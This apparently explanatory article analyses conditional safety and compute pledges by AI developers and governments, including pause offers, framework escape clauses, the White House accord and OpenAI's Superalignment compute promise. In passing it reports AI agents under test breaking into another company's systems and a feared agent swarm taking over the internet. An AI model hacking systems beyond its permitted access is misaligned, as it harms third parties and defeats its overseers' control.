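# Conditional Safety and Compute Pledges Between Governments and AI Developers

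## What a conditional pledge consists of

A conditional pledge is a public promise to do something only if a stated condition holds. AI companies and governments make such pledges about safety, for instance to pause development or to let outside assessors in, and about compute, the processing capacity needed to train and run AI models. Often the condition is an action by another party, such as a rival company slowing down, a legislature passing a law, or a foreign state reciprocating.

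These promises drew wide attention in 2026. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself*, published in June, discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement, and ended with an offer to slow down or pause if competitors verifiably did the same. In July, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported alarm inside and outside the AI companies and said the companies wanted the government to step in. By mid-September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI had all said that development needed to slow. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) noted that the proposals at the time depended on companies acting together and, to an extent, on regulation.

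This invented pledge from a developer to a government is simpler than any real one, but it shows the parts of a conditional pledge: "We will pause our next training run if every comparable developer does the same and this can be verified."

### The parts

A training run is the process by which a developer turns data into a working model, usually over weeks or months on many thousands of chips. Its largest stage is pretraining, in which the model acquires its basic abilities. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes pretraining as the most expensive and time-consuming stage of building a large language model. Training uses compute, as does inference, which means running a finished model for users. Engineers measure compute in arithmetic operations, chips or GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour's work by one graphics processor, the usual kind of AI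 chip. A "comparable developer" would be another frontier developer, meaning a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* uses the same term for the companies it wants a federal law to place duties on.

The developer that makes the promise is the promisor, and the government is the recipient. A recipient can ask for reports and complain when they do not come. Anthropic made its June offer in a public essay and did not address it to a specific recipient.

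The other developers are the trigger actors, and the trigger is the condition that brings the promise into force. In the invented pledge, the rivals must pause and their pause must be verifiable, so the promise would not take effect if every rival paused in secret. Anthropic described a meaningful pause in similarly demanding terms, with several well-resourced developers in several countries stopping under the same conditions and each able to verify the others. The Council on Foreign Relations called this scheme an extremely complex process of arms control. The word "every" makes the trigger stricter still, since a single holdout prevents the promise from taking effect. A drafter who finds that too strict can instead set a quorum, meaning a number or share of developers whose pausing is enough.

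The promised act, "pause our next training run", leaves open how much development must stop. Anthropic put off the pretraining of its next flagship model from November 2026 to January 2027, but UA.News reported that smaller-scale research inside the company continued and made up for part of the delay. A stricter version would cover that research too. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which proposes a government mandate, gives the example of requiring companies to spend all their compute on inference, which would leave none for improving models. A looser version is pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. A promisor that honoured any of these versions could tell the press that it had "slowed down".

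The invented pledge also does not say who would do the verifying. One candidate is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed that each frontier developer admit a team of these evaluators to check that it follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. He compared them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place among a bank's staff, and gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as an example of a suitable organisation. But evaluators at the promisor's offices could not establish whether the trigger had been met. The trigger actors would have to admit evaluators too, and the findings would have to reach the promisor.

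The invented pledge also lacks a deadline and an exit. A deadline can fix the date by which the rivals must have paused, after which the offer lapses, or it can fix how soon the promisor must pause once they have. Without the second kind, the promisor is never late. An exit is the event that ends the promised act. It can be:

- a date, as in the six-month halt that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, called for in 2023;
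- a test result, as in a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett under which work resumes when models meet defined safety thresholds;
- the promisor's own satisfaction, as with Anthropic's winter delay, which the company said it would extend if security work had not come far enough by January.

Anthropic acknowledged in its essay that its offer was incomplete. The closing passage, reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), states that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A commentary from the National University of Singapore (NUS) objected that the company answered none of these questions, which made its pause a deferral with no stated end. The objection seems right as far as the text goes, though it matters less if the essay is read as an opening bid rather than a promise.

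### Why promisors attach a condition

A developer that holds back alone may lose the lead to a less careful rival. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic making this argument in two parts. A lone pause would change which company is in front without producing the wider public deliberation it was meant to allow, and everyone could end up less safe if the least cautious developers used the time to catch up. On this view, the condition protects the purpose of the restraint as well as the pledging developer's revenue. Holden Karnofsky's 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank, treats this as a general problem for AI safety measures, since complete enforcement looks very hard and incomplete enforcement may put responsible companies at a disadvantage.

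Competition may well be part of what stops companies from acting alone, but some of the people running them also thought a pause was a bad idea. Felstead cites the Future of Life Institute's letter, which drew tens of thousands of signatures but led to no pauses, and attributes this to each company's doubt that the others would follow. Amodei, however, wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Someone with that view would have carried on even if every rival were guaranteed to stop.

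Frontier developers have held back without waiting for others to do the same. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 for safety and security work, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). On 30 November, it cited the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. Anthropic's postponement of at least six weeks did not depend on rivals either. Developers can therefore act alone for at least weeks at a time, though those that have done so report that it put them at a disadvantage. Neither episode is strong evidence about whether a developer could pause alone for a year.

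A developer that sincerely fears a reckless rival and one that would rather not pause at all could both sign the same conditional pledge, so the wording of the condition does not reveal the motive behind it. A better sign is how much whoever makes the pledge does to make the condition achievable, such as naming the rivals it means or saying what proof it would accept.

### Four forms

Conditional pledges come in four main forms. The examples are invented.

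| Form | Example | What the promisor owes before the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for rivals | "We will pause our next training run if every other frontier developer pauses." | Nothing |
| Waiting for a law or treaty | "We will open our data centres to inspectors once a treaty requires the same of foreign developers." | Nothing |
| Matching | "We will reserve the same share of compute for safety research as our largest rival, up to 20 per cent." | Nothing, while the rival reserves nothing |
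| Escape clause | "We will not release a model without this safeguard unless a rival releases a comparable one without it." | The whole safeguard |

A pledge that takes effect when a law passes has an advantage over one that waits for rivals, because a statute is public and dated. But if the law binds the company making the pledge, the company will have to comply anyway, and the pledge adds nothing unless it covers more than the law requires. A pledge tied to a treaty can add more, because treaties bind states, and a company may have no duty of its own until its government legislates.

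The trigger in a matching pledge is a matter of degree. If the rival reserves a share *r* and the promisor has set a limit *L*, the promisor must reserve the smaller of the two, min(*r*, *L*). With a limit of 20 per cent, the promisor must reserve 12 per cent if the rival reserves 12, and 20 per cent if the rival reserves 30. If there are several rivals, the drafter must also specify whose share counts. Matching the average and matching the lowest can be very different promises, because a single rival that reserves nothing cancels the whole obligation if the promisor only has to match the lowest.

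The escape clause works in the opposite direction from the rest, because the promisor starts out bound and a rival's conduct releases it. Karnofsky suggests that early voluntary commitments could let a company stop adhering if some actor who does not adhere is close to building more capable models. He also reproduces stricter language from METR, which requires the company to have strong reason to think that others are going ahead with comparably dangerous models, to have exhausted other ways of reducing the risk, and to say openly that its own work is no longer safe. In practice, a company could use the looser version merely because it was about to lose its lead, whereas METR's version depends on how dangerous the models are and exposes the company to public embarrassment.

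Some statements resemble these forms but do not belong to them. Anews reported that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI declared it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and called on other leading developers to make the same commitment. This was an invitation, because OpenAI's own commitment did not depend on theirs. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe AI was impossible. That condition depends on Anthropic's own judgement and involves no trigger actor. In *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight uses the term "pacing agreement" for coordinated commitments among frontier developers to slow down until safety research catches up, whereas one company can make a conditional pledge alone.

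### Capability triggers

Most of the conditional promises that AI companies published before 2026 depended instead on what a model can do. Karnofsky describes their general form, the if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, then risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if it needs time to install them.

In his worked example, the "tripwire" capability is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance, say more than 10 per cent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. Once a model can do this, the developer may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice. The developer must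 also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot meet both requirements should neither release the model nor keep it.

Testing whether a model has reached the tripwire is hard because the ideal experiment would have novices build and release a real weapon. Evaluators instead use easier tasks, such as questions about biology, and infer that a model which fails them is still some way from being dangerous. Developers then add a safety margin. Anthropic's early policy called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that also counts improvements in training methods, and aimed for a sixfold safety buffer. The developer at least owns the model it has to test, whereas a promisor whose pledge depends on what rivals do needs evidence from inside companies that have strong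 reasons to withhold it.

Pledges triggered by a capability also differ from pledges that wait for rivals in how likely they are to take effect over time. Karnofsky likes that people who disagree about the danger can accept if-then commitments, because someone who thinks the capability is decades away expects to do little beyond the tests. A pledge that waits for rivals is easy to accept for a similar reason, since a promisor who is sure that the others will never stop expects to give up nothing. But ordinary technical progress moves models towards a capability tripwire, so the promisor eventually has to act, while no comparable process moves rivals towards a pause.

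The two kinds of condition can also work together. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, as Felstead summarises it, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on that model, and the other developers, once notified, pause work on similar models. The first developer responds to a capability trigger, while the others respond to a failed test at another company.

### Two facts to check

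To check whether a promisor kept a conditional pledge, one must establish whether the trigger occurred and whether the promised act followed. Karnofsky draws a related distinction between designing an if-then commitment and ensuring that the company runs the tests correctly, interprets the results reasonably and puts effective protections in place. To ensure that companies do these things, he looks to company boards, outside auditors and, eventually, regulation.

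A pledge to wait for rivals or for a law has the form *if T, then A*, where *T* means "the trigger occurred" and *A* means "the promisor did what it promised". The promisor breaches the pledge only if *T* is true and *A* is false. A company that trains at full speed while its rivals do the same is therefore keeping its word. A company that pauses when its rivals have not is doing more than it promised, perhaps for unrelated reasons, so Anthropic's winter delay is weak evidence about whether it would honour its June offer.

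An escape clause has the form *if not T, then A*, and a company breaches it by dropping the safeguard when no rival has gone ahead without one. The reversed condition matters most when nobody knows whether T is true. Under the invented pledge, an unverifiable pause does not count, so a promisor that cannot verify one is free to keep training. Under an escape clause in METR's wording, a company that does not know what its rivals are doing must keep the safeguard, because it lacks the strong reason it would need to drop it. A clause that required only suspicion of a rival would not give this protection.

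The evidence for the two facts is in different places, and different parties need it. The promisor has to check on its rivals before it pauses. Rivals that have paused first will want to check on the promisor. The government that received the pledge has to check on all of them, though Anthropic warned in its own essay that a training run is far easier to conceal than a missile silo.

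## Safety pledges that depend on rivals or on governments

### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

OpenAI made one of the earliest conditional pledges in AI in its 2018 Charter. The company feared that late-stage work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It therefore promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that "comes close to building AGI before we do". It left the specifics to case-by-case agreements but gave a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

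This is a much larger sacrifice than a pause, since OpenAI would abandon its own attempt and put its resources behind someone else's. But the clause doesn't name anyone to decide whether the trigger has occurred, so the decision is left to OpenAI. The company would have to judge the rival's values, estimate the rival's chances from results that may be unpublished, and admit to being behind, which may be the hardest part. When two developers are roughly level, each can sincerely believe that it will finish first, so neither has a reason to stop and help the other.

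OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* restated the promise in 2023 and presented it and a cap on shareholders' returns as parts of a structure that aligned the company's incentives with a good outcome. The principles OpenAI published in April 2026 no longer include the promise. Euronews (2026) reported the change and cited a blog post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that compared AGI to a "ring of power" and argued for sharing the technology so broadly that nobody holds the ring. On that view, helping one leading project finish first would seem to add to the problem. OpenAI does not seem to have revoked the Charter itself, which was still on its website in June 2026 and still contained the clause. It also does not seem to have agreed to assist any rival.

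### Escape clauses in safety frameworks

OpenAI's detailed safety rules rely mostly on capability triggers. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it must also have safeguards during development. When it revised the framework in April 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards".

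OpenAI attached four conditions to this escape clause. It must:

- check rigorously that the dangers really have changed;
- tell the public that it is altering its requirements;
- judge that the looser requirements add no meaningful amount to the total risk of severe harm;
- keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

The trigger in OpenAI's clause is a rival's release, which outsiders can see, and OpenAI would break the clause by using it in secret. The clause is therefore stricter than the loosest version Karnofsky described, under which a company could drop its commitment because a rival was close to building a more capable model.

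The last two conditions are weaker than they look, however. OpenAI's loosening adds less to the total risk when a rival has already released more dangerous systems, so the third condition becomes easier to satisfy as the industry becomes less safe. The fourth sets a relative standard, so if a competitor has no safeguard against some misuse, almost any safeguard is more protective. The minimum required of OpenAI can therefore fall to just above the level of the least careful developer.

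OpenAI itself judges whether the clause applies. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of company leaders, oversees the framework and recommends what safeguards a model needs. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when the revised framework came out. By early December 2026, OpenAI did not appear to have announced any adjustment under the clause.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, linked its measures to the rest of the industry more loosely than OpenAI did. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it presented its mitigations as recommendations for the industry collectively and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar protocols. It did not specify how many organisations had to do so or how similar their protocols had to be. Google DeepMind therefore kept a general freedom to reconsider, whereas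 OpenAI's clause at least describes an event that would release the company.

### Anthropic's commitments about competitors

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a promise to pause that, at least on the surface, did not depend on anyone else. As Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, older versions of the company's framework for catastrophic risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), defined capability levels and the mitigations each level required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the mitigations in place before a model reached the next level.

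*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic employee who had pushed for the 2026 changes, points out that Anthropic's policy had always included a warning that the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. The post concedes that readers could easily have taken the old policy for a binding promise to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

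Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, moved the dependence on rivals into the commitments themselves. It repeats the argument that a lone pause could leave everyone less safe, and adds that the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

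The policy now separates the measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever others do from more ambitious ones that it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to take alone. The two sets can differ greatly. One example concerns models that could replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel biological weapon. For these models, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) commits the company to protections at least as strong as those it already uses for less dangerous cases. It recommends that the industry make even well-resourced attackers unlikely to get dangerous help from a model, either by circumventing its safeguards or by stealing its weights. That would probably require security at roughly the fourth level of a scale devised by RAND, an American research organisation.

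An appendix, "Commitments Related to Competitors", sets out when Anthropic will do more than its own plan. It covers three scenarios.

| Scenario | Trigger, in Anthropic's words | Promised act |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed |
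| Competitors are careful | "strong evidence" that all competitors with comparable models can make strong safety arguments | Meet or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until able to do so |
| A competitor has a better mitigation | "strong evidence" of a significant improvement that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

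The first two scenarios apply only to what Anthropic calls "highly capable" models, so they depend on a model's capability as well as on rivals. In February the company planned to treat a model as highly capable once it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. By July it had replaced this test with two others, either of which is sufficient. The first is met if Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost (within a factor of five). The second is met if the automation of AI research has plausibly helped to double the rate of progress and further acceleration is likely.

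Anthropic counts progress as doubled only if two years' worth happens in one. Its example starts from a year in which developers use three times as much compute and make their algorithms three times as efficient, an effective increase of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two such years produce an increase of 9 × 9 = 81 times, which would have to happen in one year to meet the threshold. The baseline is the fastest rate the company has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. In July it added that it would not count the threshold as crossed if progress was constant or slowing, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

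This definition matters in practice because Amodei's September essay informally describes something close to the second test. Amodei wrote that since roughly the summer AI had been advancing "drastically faster", driven primarily by its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. That description is not a measurement of a doubling. As of early December 2026, Anthropic did not appear to have declared the threshold crossed.

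The appendix also leaves out what may be the most likely case. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all about to build highly capable models, and one of the rivals has poor safety measures. Neither scenario applies, because the first requires Anthropic to be in the lead and the second requires all of its competitors to be careful. Anthropic would only have to follow the measures in its own plan and try to copy better mitigations. One careless company would cancel the stronger obligation, as in the invented pledge to pause if "every" developer does.

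In the first scenario, the duty to delay requires stronger evidence to begin than to end. It begins only when Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody is close behind. It ends when the company no longer believes it has "a significant lead", which requires no particular evidence. The word "significant" has no numerical threshold, and a company under commercial pressure might easily stop believing in its lead.

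Anthropic makes these judgements itself, and it warned that in many cases it would not have enough information to know whether a scenario applied. It also controls the text. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to oversee its public mission. The company issued four further versions between April and July 2026 and logged the changes publicly. In the April revision, it said it would strongly consider pausing even if none of the three scenarios applied. It later postponed pretraining its next model. That decision fits the April statement better than it fits the appendix, because the company did not claim that any rival had met a condition.

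### Offers to slow down together

In June, Anthropic offered to slow down or pause alongside its competitors. The offer addressed a case the appendix leaves out, in which several developers are roughly level. Anthropic did not name the competitors or a judge, and no such slowdown had begun by early December 2026.

In July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that industry, government and society might need "the option to buy time" to deal with new dangers, improve security and tighten supervision (quoted in Reece, 2026). According to the blogger thezvi (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*), the signatories included Amodei and several of his co-founders, the heads of strategy and of AI safety at Google DeepMind, and Meta's chief scientist.

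The letter calls for the means to slow down but leaves open whether anyone should use them. People who thought a slowdown premature could therefore sign it, which probably helped attract such senior signatories. However, it does not promise any action or specify what would trigger one, and most signatories could not make commitments for their employers. Anthropic endorsed the letter as a company and cited its June research on recursive self-improvement as a reason to build tools for deliberate pacing.

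Amodei gave the idea a structure in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay. He was especially worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. A slowdown that gained even one or two extra years before models reached critical capabilities could, he thought, greatly reduce the risk, provided that developers used the time for safety research. His plan had three steps, and each depends on different people:

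1. **Embedded evaluators.** Anthropic committed to admit them without waiting for anyone, and called on governments to make other frontier developers do the same.
2. **Coordination within democracies.** Frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This needs rivals to take part, and Amodei thought that some useful forms of it were "legally challenging" and would need government support.
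3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Amodei did not insist on that order. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him arguing that, because laws take time, companies should work together on voluntary standards in parallel. The first step is an unconditional pledge, while the other two are proposals for agreements that others would have to join.

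Altman replied the same day that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that he also said OpenAI would adopt independent evaluators with employee-level access. This pledge matched one Anthropic had already made, so its condition was already met. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied only "Dario is right", which made no checkable promise. Outlook India reasonably treats neither reply as a full endorsement of the plan.

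The matching pledge had some effect. Amodei reported that by the end of November Anthropic had begun to work with embedded evaluators. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi called both companies' commitment excellent but judged that neither was giving evaluators the full access it had promised, partly because both had intellectual property to protect. Even so, Altman's reply is the clearest case among these texts of one developer's safety promise bringing about another's. Anthropic had not waited for OpenAI, so OpenAI could not cite a rival's inaction as a reason to refuse.

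The two companies kept releasing frontier models in the meantime. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, an article on a Bulgarian news site, reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, and that both companies said they meant to moderate the pace of such work, not end it. This is consistent with pacing as Amodei defines it, but it means outsiders cannot tell from a list of releases whether a company is keeping its word.

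### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven AI developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration on matters such as testing models before release. The companies intended these commitments to remain in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The commitments therefore applied from the start and would end when a legislature or regulator replaced them with rules of its own.

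That design avoids a long wait for the trigger, but the commitments appoint nobody to decide whether a regulation covers "substantially the same issues". California has since passed SB 53, a law on frontier AI safety for which Anthropic maintains a separate compliance framework. A company could argue that a state law like this releases it from its promises. If only a federal law counts, the promises were still in force in late November 2026, when Amodei was offering an early outline of one.

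The second set came on 29 September 2026, seventeen days after Amodei's essay. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose text is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, an executive order of the same day told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allowed.

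The accord opens by making each company answerable for the safety of its own technology and for earning the trust of customers and the public. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the clauses that follow. Each company undertakes to set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment. Alignment means how far a model behaves as its developers intend. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they must ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
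2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they are operating as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work, receives reports from the internal team and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg as calling it a significant positive step that the leaders of every major American lab had committed to these controls and audits.

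The signatories also thought that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but the companies committed to them "regardless of whether this is required". The accord is therefore not a conditional pledge, since no rival has to act first and a future law does not end the promise, as it does under the 2023 commitments. Its weakness is that it lets each company decide what compliance means. Business Standard notes that it establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Each company selects its own auditor, which reports to a committee of that company's board.

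Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. The accord's third layer does resemble that proposal, but an auditor who visits occasionally could satisfy the accord, whereas Amodei had asked for a permanent team inside each company. The accord does not limit the pace of development.

All four layers are duties of the companies, although the president also signed the accord. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the accord's flexibility but criticizes it for leaving unclear when, how and on what grounds the government may intervene. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding".

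Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised Trump's terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Trump did not offer to help the companies slow down, so Amodei's second step lacked the government support that Amodei thought parts of it required. Amodei still signed the accord, which suggests that he saw it as compatible with asking for more.

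### Proposals for a law

Amodei asked for more on 30 November, in the sequel to his September essay. He proposed that Congress legislate on five principles, which would bind only companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026) and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* set them out in detail:

- **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess risks when they begin to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, as well as when they release it. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
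- **Testing and audits.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to admit them, as Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to do.
- **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** After developing a much more capable model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next generation, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
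- **Pacing by capability.** Regulators could block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei preferred this to a cap on compute, but he proposed no values for the thresholds.

The fourth principle shows how much further Amodei would go if the rules covered everyone. Anthropic is already testing a waiting period in which it does not use a model that advances the frontier for capabilities research (work to make future models more capable) until 14 days after training ends. During that time, it still uses the model for safety and security research if it finds the model safe enough. Fourteen days is about a sixth to a quarter of the wait he wants a law to impose. Anthropic may have practical reasons to start small, but the gap is roughly what one would expect from a company that fears losing ground to rivals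 that do not wait.

None of Anthropic's voluntary steps depends on Congress. According to Diario TI, Amodei presented them as experiments, not permanent commitments, so the company remains free to end them. He argued that self-regulation is not enough because a single company that fails to comply could endanger the public. He wanted a law to make compliance compulsory, as it is in aviation and pharmaceuticals, even for companies that make no voluntary promises. He also wanted federal rules to set a minimum that states could exceed, and to leave companies liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care.

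The proposal drew objections from people who want stronger restraints. thezvi agreed with much of it but doubted that the assessments and audits would have any force, since a company could satisfy the letter of the rules without changing its conduct. Amodei had rejected a pause, and thezvi asked him to say whether he would favour an indefinite one that included every relevant party and, if not, why. Amodei's view that a pause is infeasible is compatible with Anthropic's June offer to join one if circumstances change, but his view that a pause is undesirable makes the offer harder to believe.

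Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, replied to Amodei that "Laws are better" than blog posts. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. OpenAI also asked for common standards in its statement on human control, published the same day as Amodei's essay.

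By early December 2026, the developers that wanted to go slower were waiting for a government to bind their competitors, while the White House expected the companies to regulate themselves and treated legislation as a possible later step. Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January 2027. That could bring a law closer, but the most determined supporters of legislation do not all want the same law, since Casar and Sanders would ban a technology that Amodei believes his company can build safely.

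The table lists the promises by date and gives their status as of early December 2026. "None known" means that whoever made the promise had not publicly announced that the trigger had occurred.

| Pledge | Trigger | Judge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018: stop competing and assist | A safety-conscious project comes close to AGI first | OpenAI, by default | None known; missing from the April 2026 principles |
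| White House commitments, 2023: keep voluntary safety promises | Regulation of substantially the same issues ends them | Nobody named | Probably still running, unless state law counts |
| Google DeepMind's framework, February 2025: apply mitigations | May depend on similar protocols elsewhere | Google DeepMind | None known |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025: keep safeguards | A rival's release without comparable safeguards permits adjustment | OpenAI | None known |
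| Anthropic's RSP, February 2026: delay while in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Anthropic | None known |
| Anthropic's RSP, February 2026: match careful competitors | Strong evidence that all competitors with such models contain the risk | Anthropic | None known |
| Anthropic's offer, June 2026: slow down or pause | Competitors verifiably do the same | Nobody named | No joint slowdown |
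| Altman's promise, September 2026: admit embedded evaluators | Anthropic's own commitment | Nobody named | Trigger met at once; access incomplete, according to thezvi |
| White House Accord, September 2026: four layers of controls and audits | None | Each company, its auditor and its board | Six companies signed; no federal law has followed |

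## Compute pledges and their conditions

The term "compute pledge" can mean three different promises. A developer may reserve part of its own compute for safety work, a company may give computing time to public researchers, or a government may let another country buy advanced chips if that country invests in return. Usually, only the chip deals depend on another party's actions. The other two are still relevant because a rival that offers to match them must know how much compute they involve, which is often hard to establish.

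### OpenAI's 20 per cent

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment and gave itself four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability, which would then help align more capable systems. OpenAI said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", according to Longterm Wiki's copy of the announcement.

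OpenAI made this pledge unconditionally, without waiting for a rival to act or a law to pass, so anyone checking it only had to establish whether the company had delivered the compute.

OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received the promised amount. His half-dozen sources said it got far less, through an ordinary budget that the company reassessed every quarter. The team could also request "flex" compute between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely refused. The team published an experiment in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

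Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. But Leike's public complaint that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" supports their account. Five sources said the problem grew worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, while another said the team had lacked compute from the start. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent. That figure is second-hand, and the summary does not explain how it was calculated.

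In 2024 OpenAI gave a different account of its promise, writing that the 20 per cent had always been for safety work across the whole company, over several years, and that it was still honouring the commitment. This is hard to reconcile with the original announcement, in which OpenAI introduced one team and dedicated the compute to "this effort". Kahn's reporting does not refute the broader version, however, because his sources described only the team's budget. If all safety work counts, OpenAI has to decide what qualifies as safety work. Testing a product before release might, although the company would probably have done that anyway.

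OpenAI now publishes some measurements of its research. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the number of experiments per researcher had reached its highest level since the company began tracking it in January 2025. More than half of the successful tasks that took AI agents four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene. The figures Fortune reported did not include the share of compute used for safety. Experiments per researcher could rise even if none of the additional experiments concerned safety.

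### What the percentage is a percentage of

One of Kahn's sources said nobody gave the Superalignment team a clear way to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, or 5 per cent a year. It could also have meant 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Since the four years run until July 2027, OpenAI could in principle claim that most of the compute is still to come.

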